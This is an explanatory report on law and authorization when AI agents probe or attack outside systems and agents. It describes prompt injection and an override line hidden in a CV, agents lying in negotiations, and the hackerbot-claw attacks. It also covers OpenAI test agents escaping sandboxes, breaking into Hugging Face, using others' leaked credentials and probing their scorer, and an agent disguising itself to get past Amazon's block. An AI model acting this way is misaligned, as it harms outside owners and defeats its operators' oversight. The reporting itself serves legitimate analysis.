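# Authorization and liability when AI agents probe other organizations' AI agents

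## What does it mean for one organization's agent to probe another's?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as browsing, sending messages or running code, to pursue a goal. Companies use agents to order supplies, answer customers and test software. The system that receives an agent's messages often belongs to another company and also runs on an AI model. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), a trade-press report, describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts. Researchers at Salesforce, a software company that sells such agents, tested a consumer version in *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Their buyer and seller agents bargained over ten terms of a car purchase, including price, warranty, trade-in and delivery date.

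Probing means sending a system inputs, beyond what an ordinary request needs, to find out how it behaves, what information it holds or where it is weak. A shopper does a mild form of this by walking towards the door to see whether the seller lowers the price. An AI agent can probe thousands of times in an afternoon without anyone approving each message, and it can go on from questions to manipulation or a break-in. Whether the probing amounts to hard bargaining, breach of contract or a crime depends largely on authorization, which means permission to use a computer system in a certain way, given by someone entitled to give it.

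### Agents and the routes they take

Definitions of an agent differ mainly in how much freedom from supervision they require. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents as systems that pursue complex goals with only limited human oversight. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) counts anything that uses AI to select and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each one, including drones and agents created by other agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, applies four criteria. First, the system makes consequential decisions without continuous input from the user. Second, it pursues broad goals, which in practice means using a tool at least three times on its own initiative. Third, it can change things outside the conversation, which rules out a chatbot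 that only answers questions. Fourth, it can handle varied and loosely specified tasks.

Twelve of the 30 products were chat applications with tools attached, 13 were platforms on which businesses build agents for routine work, and five were browser agents, which operate web pages by clicking and typing. Some of them run with little human supervision. Staufer and colleagues found that users of Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, could not easily intervene once a task had begun. Several of the business platforms start their agents when an event occurs, such as an email arriving, and the agents carry out the task without human involvement.

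An agent can reach an outside system in four main ways. It can open a web page and use it much as a person would. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents sometimes do this in a browser where the user has already logged in. An agent can also call an application programming interface (API), a set of commands the system's owner offers to other software, usually to holders of a key. It can type into a chat window meant for customers. Or it can use an agent protocol, a shared format for messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data sources, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents exchange messages as peers. At the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 products supported MCP and six supported A2A. Such a protocol can show that an agent has technical permission to act but, as Blycha and colleagues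 point out, not who is legally responsible for the agent or under what legal authority it acted.

The other organization may not know that it is dealing with an agent. For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the product is AI. Six of the products presented themselves to websites as something close to an ordinary Chrome browser.

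### The people behind an agent

The developer is the company that trains the model an agent runs on. The operator is the person or organization that sets up and deploys the agent. The user is the person whose request the agent acts on, who may also be the operator. The target is the organization whose system or agent receives the contact, whether or not the contact is hostile.

Real products blur these roles. The software company HubSpot sells a kit called Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents on OpenAI's models. OpenAI is then the developer and the business that deploys the agent is its operator, but HubSpot has made many of the choices that an operator would otherwise make. According to Staufer and colleagues, neither the platform nor the business fully controls or can inspect what the other contributes. The business cannot inspect the model, for example, and there will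 be uses the platform did not foresee. A target that wants to complain may therefore face three companies, each of which knows only part of what happened.

Operators also tend to give an agent a goal and leave the method open. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its office in 2025, under the name Claudius, the instructions let the agent stock more unusual items than the usual snacks and drinks. This freedom is the main reason to use an agent. But an operator who asks for a profit, or for the best price, has not said what the agent may do to the other side to get it.

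### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed where an AI model will read it and written so that the model takes it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system, because the recruiter's own software feeds the CV to the model.

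This works because a language model predicts what text comes next, and nothing in its construction marks one part of its input as an order and another as material to work on. The operator's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched from outside deserve very different degrees of trust. Yet *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the software joins them into a single sequence of tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), and the same layers of the model handle all of it.

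Telephone engineers once had a similar problem. Old networks carried voices and switching commands on the same line, so a caller who whistled the right tone could control the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how the telephone company AT&T ended this by moving the commands to a separate channel, an arrangement that became standard in the 1980s. Database programmers can likewise stop malicious commands typed into web forms by writing queries so that the database never executes what a visitor types. Language models have no comparable fix so far, and David C thinks there may never be one. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that it is impossible to completely prevent such attacks when a model represents instructions and data in the same mathematical space and nothing enforces a separation.

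The proof does not rule out making attacks rarer and less harmful. Developers can train models to give priority to the operator's instructions, and operators can label outside text as data. David C puts more weight on ordinary software that limits what the agent can do, whatever it has read, and passes on the rule of thumb that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. A sender may also try to take over an agent and fail. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injected instruction from the success of the attack, which requires the model to follow the instruction.

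A sales agent is hard to protect because its job is to read strangers' messages and act on them. An operator can tell a CV-scoring model to treat everything in a CV as information rather than instructions, but a sales agent has to consider customers' requests. A request for a discount may differ by only a few words from an injected order to grant one.

### Four legal questions

Computer misuse laws vary by country, but a court applying one usually has to decide whether a computer was accessed, whether the access was unauthorized, what state of mind the person who caused it had, and what loss followed. The main such law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA).

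Somebody who logs in to a server has clearly accessed it, but access is harder to identify when somebody sends a message through a channel the owner opened to the public and the message makes the owner's system do something the owner never wanted.

Authorization raises questions about who may give permission and about its scope, meaning which systems and actions it covers, how much use it allows and for how long. Pattison and colleagues trace the American rules to disputes over scrapers, comparatively simple programs that collect material from websites. They argue that these rules suit agents badly, because an operator can confine an agent to tasks that its user is able and entitled to perform. They argue from the users' side, and website owners have interests of their own, but the difference they identify between scrapers and agents is real.

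State of mind covers what a person intended and what they knew about the missing permission. Statutes differ in the intent and knowledge they require. With agents, it may be hard even to identify whose state of mind matters, since the user, the operator and the developer can all be unaware of the particular message that got the agent into a system.

Some laws punish the intrusion itself, while others allow a lawsuit only if the damage reaches a certain level. Trespass to chattels, an older American doctrine that protects movable property from interference, shows how much the outcome can depend on damage. Pattison and colleagues recall that in 2000 a federal court stopped an auction aggregator whose crawler accounted for about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. Three years later, California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a man who had emailed tens of thousands of its employees,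 because he had neither damaged nor impaired its servers.

### One purchase in five steps

Suppose company A's buying agent deals with company B's sales agent. An employee in A's purchasing department has told the buying agent to get the best price it can, and nobody at A reads its messages before they go out. A is the operator, the employee is the user and B is the target. The developer is a third company that may never have heard of A or B. A's agent then does the following.

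1. It asks for a price.
2. It sends 2,000 varied queries to infer the lowest price that B would accept.
3. It falsely claims to have an offer from a rival supplier.
4. It sends text meant to make B's agent reveal its instructions or accept a sale for one dollar.
5. It uses a password that B's agent let slip to open B's customer database.

Most people would call the price request ordinary business, because B set up a sales agent to receive such requests. Most would call the last step an intrusion, because B never offered its customer records to anyone, and leaking a password does not give others permission to use it. B does look careless, since under the rule of thumb that David C passes on, an agent talking to an unknown buyer would have had no password to give away. But people do not usually excuse an intrusion because the victim was careless.

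The steps in between are harder to classify. With the 2,000 queries, A's agent is trying to find B's reservation price, the limit beyond which B would rather walk away. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes a bag of rice that the seller could sell elsewhere for $1 and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $2. Any price in between leaves both better off, so a buyer who learns the seller's limit can keep nearly all of the $1 difference. Trying to estimate that limit is a normal part of bargaining. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, even requires the buyer's agent to write down its current estimate of the seller's limit as the talks proceed.

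Agents change the scale of probing. If B's agent accepted every offer above its limit and refused every offer below it, a buyer free to back out could find a limit anywhere between zero and $15,000 to the nearest dollar in 14 offers, by halving the range each time. Real agents answer less consistently, so it helps to send many queries that vary the quantity, wording and pretext. Sometimes a direct question is enough. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was instructed to keep a car seller's minimum secret but, when asked directly, replied that the seller would go as low as $12,000. Li and Shi tested 13 models on similar tasks. The nine that were best at declining such probes while still following their own side's instructions leaked a withheld fact in 12% of the test conversations. If that rate held for B's agent, and each attempt were independent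 of the last, the chance of at least one leak in 40 conversations would be over 99%. Three other models hardly leaked, but they failed to carry out legitimate requests in about two thirds of their conversations, so a company cannot easily solve the problem by choosing an agent that discloses less. Each of A's 2,000 queries looks like something a customer might send, but together they extract a figure that B meant to keep secret, and B pays for the computing. It is not obvious how many queries a buyer can send before it is no longer shopping.

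Inventing a rival offer is an old haggling tactic, and agents use it without being told to lie. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, models run competing vending-machine businesses and were told to make more money than the other models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fabricated competitors' quotes when it negotiated with suppliers. Sellers' agents mislead too. *Used Car Salesbots?* shows one with a limit of $1.29 offering $1.95 as a "fair price". Between two people, the law of fraud and contracts would govern such a lie, if any law applied. When the lie is told to an agent, it enters a computer and alters what the computer does, and it is far from obvious whether the law should treat it differently for that reason.

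Manipulative text comes closest to hacking in its purpose, yet it can look like ordinary conversation. In December 2023 a user got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a new Tahoe, a large sport utility vehicle, for $1. According to the AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* entry, the user had manipulated the chatbot's objective so that it would agree with any statement, and the chatbot described the deal as legally binding, with "no takesies backsies". That was prompt injection, but ordinary persuasion can also work. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Claude, running the office shop, gave steep discounts to employees who pushed for them, and that a later version at *The Wall Street Journal*'s offices lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Venkit and colleagues found that adding images made a seller's agent about 17% more persuasive in sales scenarios. Li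 and Shi separate social pressure, such as flattery and false urgency, from injected commands. The distinction is useful at the extremes, but some messages do both, and all of them arrive through the same chat window without bypassing any access controls.

The order of the steps also doesn't reliably show how much damage each one does. A's agent might open the customer database and leave without copying anything, while the patient questioning about prices could cost B part of its margin on every later sale to A.

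## What have agents already done to outsiders' systems and agents?

Most of the documented cases from 2026 resemble the break-in at the end of company A's purchase and have very little in common with the haggling before it. Agents got into code repositories, servers and websites, sometimes because a test environment had an open internet connection and sometimes because the agents found their own way out. Most of what researchers know about agents bargaining with or misleading each other comes from experiments. But one case from early in the year involved both a string of break-ins and an attempt to manipulate another organization's agent.

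### hackerbot-claw

In late February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw began attacking public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and propose changes to one another's work. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5", an Anthropic model, and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. The most complete report is *hackerbot-claw* by Sharma (2026), who co-founded StepSecurity, a company that sells protection against such attacks. The targets included projects run by Microsoft, the monitoring company DataDog and Aqua Security, whose free scanner Trivy checks other companies' software for vulnerabilities.

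According to its own description, the account hackerbot-claw worked from an index of 47 kinds of weakness, then scanned projects, verified the flaws and attacked without help. If that is true, software chose the targets and a person chose at most the type of target. GitHub lets anyone propose a change to a public project, and many projects run automatic checks on each proposal. The account used such proposals to make the projects' own machines run its commands, in some cases with the owner's privileges. Careless settings made this possible, but the owners had invited strangers only to propose changes, not to run commands.

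Aqua Security suffered the most damage. Nineteen minutes after the attacker's code ran, the account used a stolen credential to write directly to the Trivy project, where it left a message claiming to have revoked the credential and telling the owner "You're safe now". Whoever held the credential also made the project private, deleted years of releases and published a suspicious extension for a popular code editor. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, found that the extension contained code to use victims' own agents against them, by launching five AI coding assistants on a developer's machine and having them collect credentials.

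hackerbot-claw also went after an agent directly. A project called ambient-code used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to review proposed changes. The attacker proposed a change that replaced the project's standing instructions to the reviewer with text telling it to alter the project's front page and post a fake approval. The reviewer, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the text as prompt injection, refused to follow it and warned the project not to accept the change. A second, subtler version posed as ordinary review guidelines, and the reviewer refused that too, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

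The refusals are encouraging, but there were only two, and the project had a second defence. Although it recklessly let any GitHub user start the reviewer, it restricted the reviewer to a few commands that could not change files. The attack would therefore have largely failed even if the model had believed the text. If the attacker's profile was accurate, both agents ran on models from the same developer.

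That profile may be misleading, because a person could have picked every target and written the description as a boast or a cover. Cohen calls the account only "autonomous or semi-autonomous". Reports also disagree about the damage. Sharma says in one place that the attacker ran code in at least four of seven projects, and in another that it did so in at least six. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) puts the number at five of seven. Cohen counts six targets and confirms three, treating Microsoft and DataDog as unproven. The counts differ partly because the reports use different standards of proof. Sharma infers some successes from steps that took minutes when they should have taken milliseconds. DataDog fixed its settings within nine hours, and GitHub removed the account.

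### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was both developer and operator. It was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into software prepared for the test and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities and ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct access to the internet. The agents had permission to attack only the prepared software.

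The incident began with tasks that may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Stuck agents found that they could leave notes for each other in an internal service that supplied software packages, and that they could reach the internet through it. Once online, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, though no person had pointed them to it.

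On 10 July one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. Over the next three days, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents combined leaked credentials with previously unknown flaws, ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

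OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) had written in its initial disclosure that the agents broke in to obtain the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags. The agents mainly wanted to know how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check whether they had earned a flag by the intended route. The scorer made no such check, so attacking Hugging Face did not improve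 their scores.

Some agents recognized that they lacked permission. One wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against its goal. Another stopped because its task did not extend to Hugging Face's real systems. When a fellow agent posted the word GO and a six-minute deadline, the agent that had stopped accepted this as permission to continue, writing, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" The fellow agent had no authority over Hugging Face's servers.

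Other agents declined, and one called the activity "clearly unethical", but at the height of the attack more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. The passages OpenAI published show that a model can state that it lacks permission and still continue, but OpenAI selected them, so they cannot show how common such doubts were.

The agents also affected outsiders other than Hugging Face. One agent took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login, and used it to launch further activity. Agents also used a leaked credential for another service, which OpenAI does not name, to store stolen keys and tools. OpenAI counted four such accounts on four services in connection with the Hugging Face attack. In two of them, the agents only read data.

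Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July about strange activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to discover the connection to the intrusion a day later, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, a team had noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced another alert to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised the responders that they did not need to stop it.

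Afterwards OpenAI stopped the evaluation, locked away the internal research model behind most of the attack and delayed some training. Hugging Face chose not to sue, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an investigation by MIT Technology Review. The summary also relays a criticism that OpenAI limited the outside investigators' access and time and had the final say over publication. Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days on OpenAI's premises, state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The main facts don't depend on OpenAI's account alone, because by the time the two companies compared notes, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files.

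### A wiki, a package registry and a government site

Other OpenAI agents had been leaving traces on public websites since May 2026. OpenAI had given them timed tasks that required looking things up, in an environment that was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the agents found they could write to DSEWiki, an obscure German programming wiki. They used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions, and kept posting after the administrator began deleting their pages.

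Estimates of the agents' activity vary with what people count. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, while the researchers who found the activity counted about 18,000 posts across several sites, roughly 17,000 of them on DSEWiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) adds that the agents posted under 3,700 different names they had given themselves. In some posts, they discussed how to impersonate the site's moderators.

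The wiki's software let visitors edit, so an agent that looked only at the page would have seen no barrier to editing. But OpenAI had not intended its agents to write anywhere, and the administrator's deletions made it fairly clear that the posts were unwelcome.

The public learned of the wiki activity in September from independent researchers, although OpenAI had known for weeks. In a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full, the company said it had considered the activity "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared". It contrasted this with the Hugging Face case, which it had treated as a security incident and disclosed the day after making the connection. By that reasoning, whether an outsider hears about an agent on its website depends on how the agent's operator classifies the event.

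A week later three of the same researchers linked OpenAI agents to an attack on RubyGems, a registry of packages for the Ruby programming language. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026), the first package appeared on 5 May and more than 2,000 followed on 11 and 12 May. The maintainers closed the registry to new users for about four days. The agents were apparently using the packages, and a related documentation service that processed them, to fetch public information from the websites of British local councils. The agents could have read this information lawfully by simpler means if their own environment had allowed it.

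The researchers based their attribution on package names containing "oai", code that looked machine-written and similarities to the wiki activity. A later batch of packages, in June, requested 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the overlap in files and techniques the most convincing evidence, since OpenAI had confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. Willison also notes that the agents tried to steal access keys through a flaw that RubyGems fixed more than two months later, and that nobody knows whether they succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI described the tasks as benign. The tasks may well have been benign, but the registry's maintainers had to deal with the methods the agents used to carry them out.

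*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a milder case, in which agents searched the web for exposed access keys and used them to download data from an FBI crime statistics site. They found one key on an obscure GitHub page. The data were public and almost anybody could have applied for a key, so the researchers concluded that the agents had "only" got around restrictions meant to keep bots out, but the agents still used keys that the site had issued to other people. Elsewhere, they made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher and requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. In doing so, they wrote one person's access key into a log that anyone could read.

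### Tests that reached real companies

In the Hugging Face case, agents went beyond where they had permission to attack. In another case, the agent roughly followed its instructions, which led it to an outsider's system. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, had given an OpenAI model a fictional target whose name happened to match a real internet address. Irregular had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular paused the tests, and the affected parties were notified.

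The person who invented the name unknowingly chose the target. The model had permission from its tester, Irregular, but Irregular could not give permission on behalf of a website it had never heard of. A human penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) would face the same problem if a client wrote down the wrong address, but would probably check who owned the site before starting.

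Irregular also dealt with related incidents involving other AI companies in the same test environment. Anthropic, Meta and Google have each disclosed intrusions by their models, in less public detail. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, an Associated Press article, that Anthropic's models hacked three outside organizations during testing. *Media Monitor* refers to four incidents, which may be consistent with Tucker's figure because it counts incidents rather than victims. Meta attributed its case to a "misconfiguration" that let a model reach the internet and hack another company. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked other companies. Britain's AI Security Institute gave agents it was testing internet access so that they could download tools, and those agents also acted on real outside accounts.

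In nearly all of these cases, agents entered ordinary systems such as servers, websites and registries, rather than questioning or bargaining with another organization's agent. The cases still bear on authorization between agents because they show what agents do when they find access that nobody clearly authorized, which can also happen in a conversation. Without being told to, OpenAI's agents used leaked credentials at Hugging Face, on the FBI site and on several other services, much as company A's buying agent used the leaked password.

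### Experiments in which agents meet agents

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market to see how agents treat each other when both sides have something to gain. Each customer's agent received a request, such as a meal with certain dishes, searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, compared offers and paid. The main experiments used 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers then had some businesses cheat by inventing awards or credentials, claiming large numbers of happy customers, stirring up fears about competitors or inserting prompt injections into their messages.

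Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every tactic. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, prompt injection diverted all payments to the dishonest sellers. With the smaller models, false claims of authority and popularity also helped those sellers. These models date from 2025, and current ones may do better. The experimenters also told the sellers' agents to cheat, so the results measure how easily a buyer's agent can be manipulated, not how often a seller's agent would try to manipulate it without being told to.

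The same experiments showed that buyers' agents strongly preferred the first acceptable offer they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better product. A company could exploit this weakness without deception by replying sooner. No rule against hacking would cover that, and it is hard to see why one should.

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts, long-term memory, a chat server and the ability to run commands on a computer. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, some helpfully and some with hostile intent. The paper describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, gave away private information and in some instances passed unsafe practices on to other agents. One agent refused a direct request for a social security number contained in an email, but forwarded the whole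 email, including the number, when asked for that instead.

That last failure resembles the leaks that Li and Shi measured in negotiating agents. Li and Shi ran many conversations under fixed conditions, so they could measure how often leaks occurred. *Agents of Chaos* was an exploratory study in which people looked for failures, so its eleven cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Most of the pressure on the agents in that study also came from humans.

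On the Hugging Face message board, agents persuaded other agents without an experimenter arranging it. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents whose work they sampled at random, nine had at some point received tasks that traced back to it. It also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little of their working budget left and talked them into experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. Some recruiters applied considerable pressure. The agents all belonged to OpenAI, and many shared an interest in fooling the scorer, so they might have been more suspicious of a rival company's agent. But OpenAI concluded that its agents "are not thoroughly discerning about whom they collaborate with".

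Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, propose a way to measure this sort of alliance. They give a team of agents a joint problem with a known best solution and see whether some members form a coalition to pursue their own goal. They measure regret, the gap between the best result the team could have reached and the one it did reach. The method suits a cooperative team, but a buyer and a seller have no agreed joint goal, and each is supposed to look after itself. A similar test for company A and company B would first have to define what fair dealing requires.

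### How often this happens

The cases are too numerous and come from too many developers to blame on one strange model, but the record supports few other conclusions about how often they occur. The figures for the Hugging Face incident are unusually good, but even there the attack rate depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests concerned. If that means at least 20,000, the 700 or so attackers were at most 3.5% of them. Among agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, however, more than 90% took part. An agent's chance of attacking depended heavily on whether it had met others already doing so.

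Test conditions also differ from commercial use. OpenAI had removed safeguards that its customers' agents have, and it had set tasks that may have been impossible. When it later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its ordinary ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI was measuring its own product, on the test where it had the most reason to improve its results. Even so, the July figures are not a reliable measure of how often purchasing agents break into suppliers.

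The opposite error, missing agents' activity, is just as likely. Outsiders found the wiki and RubyGems activity partly because the agents had put "oai" and similar labels in their names. They found the Vanderbilt requests because a university published its traffic statistics. Agents without such labels would have been harder to trace. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding new sites within days of the first report. Companies have limited legal reasons to help these volunteers. According to *Media Monitor*, the AI transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois require reports only of "critical safety incidents", such as those with more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. None of the cases here came close to those figures.

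*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and operators keep records of an agent's activity, especially the tools it used and its written reasoning, and give them to investigators on request. Such records made it possible to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack in detail. For hackerbot-claw, outsiders had little more than GitHub's logs and the account's own boasts, so they still cannot say whether a person was choosing the targets.

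Mild probing leaves even less evidence. A supplier in company B's position may not know that it is dealing with an agent. It could receive 2,000 questions about price from one buyer in an afternoon, record only a high volume of inquiries, and have no incident to report.

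## Whose permission counts, the user's or the system owner's?

Suppose the supplier, company B, does notice that the buyer from company A is software, and replies that it deals only with people. The employee at A may still ask B for a price, and people can usually delegate to someone or something else the authority to do what they may do themselves. But B owns the computer that answers, and owners can usually decide who uses their property. American courts have faced this conflict mainly in disputes over consumer websites, where a customer with a valid password uses software that the website's owner wants to keep out.

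### Facebook v. Power Ventures

Power Ventures ran a social network that competed with Facebook. Facebook users gave Power access to their accounts, and Power caused messages to go out on Facebook as part of a promotional campaign. Facebook put up technical blocks and sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Power carried on.

In 2016 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that Power had violated the CFAA. The court reasoned that the users controlled their own data, but that Facebook stored it on its servers. In a passage Wu quotes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, the court concluded that Power "needed authorization both from individual Facebook users" and from Facebook. Once Facebook had withdrawn its permission, the users' consent was not enough.

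On a broad reading, the decision lets the system owner override the user's permission. A user could log in and send messages by hand, but a company that sent the same messages on the user's behalf would break a criminal law once Facebook had told it to stop. Amazon relied on the case when it tried to block a shopping agent.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

The agent was the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can find and buy items on Amazon through a customer's own account when the customer asks. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written for Amazon on 31 October 2025, traces the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep agents off Amazon until the two companies had reached terms. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's assistant operating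 in customers' accounts and asked Perplexity to identify the agent. Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked the agent. Amazon says that within 24 hours Perplexity had released a new version that got around the block.

Every browser sends websites a short piece of text, called a user-agent string, that names the browser. Comet sent the string for Google Chrome. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), a detailed summary of the appeal ruling, the dispute centered on Perplexity's refusal to send a string that identified the agent. Perplexity had an obvious reason to refuse, since Amazon could have used that string to block the agent.

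Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues and requires the plaintiff to show that it will probably win. Judge Maxine Chesney granted it on 9 March 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Amazon had not authorized Perplexity's access and that the customers' permission made no difference. That was the rule from *Power Ventures*, though Chesney thought the question was close. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit put it on hold in the week it was due to start.

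### How the court decided who had entered Amazon

On 4 August a three-judge panel cancelled the injunction. To win under the part of the CFAA at issue, a company must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, lacked authorization or went beyond it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Chesney had concentrated on authorization, but the panel based its decision on access and did not go on to consider authorization.

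It took the meaning of the word from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that describes access as "the act of entering a computer system" or part of one. So the panel had to decide who enters Amazon's system when a customer shops with Comet. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out how the judges understood the technology:

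1. The user's browser fetches a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant, which runs in that browser, sends screenshots and the user's request to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as to press a button on the page.
4. The assistant carries out the instruction, and the browser sends any resulting request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the panel found that Perplexity had not entered them directly. Amazon argued that Perplexity had entered through the assistant. At the hearing, Amazon's lawyer pointed out that the shopping would stop if somebody cut the connection to Perplexity, even with the user still at the computer, according to *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork by a former Mozilla employee.

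The panel disagreed. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges took to mean a person, and the assistant is "a tool, not a person". The customer was the person using the tool. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the panel thought those activities "by themselves" did not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

If the assistant is a tool, it cannot be the one who accessed Amazon, but this reasoning leaves open whether it was the user's tool or Perplexity's. The definition of "whoever" that the panel cited includes companies, so Perplexity could count as a person, and its servers determined which buttons to press. The CFAA uses the same words for civil suits and prosecutions, so the judges relied partly on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had gained access illegally,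 its customers might be guilty of helping it, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant a law against hacking to cover people who shop with a browser.

The California law was harder to fit into this account because it also covers somebody who causes a computer to be accessed. The panel said the user was still the one accessing Amazon or causing the access, but one could equally say that Perplexity's instructions caused each request.

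The panel did not overrule *Power Ventures*. It observed that the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had spent most of its analysis on authorization. Cooley adds that the facts also differed, because Power's own systems had sent messages on Facebook directly. The judges also recognized that Comet's assistant did more than the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), which only collected data that Meta had already sent to users.

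The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon feared that the assistant would choose worse products or prices, but the judges expected customers to blame the assistant they had chosen. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

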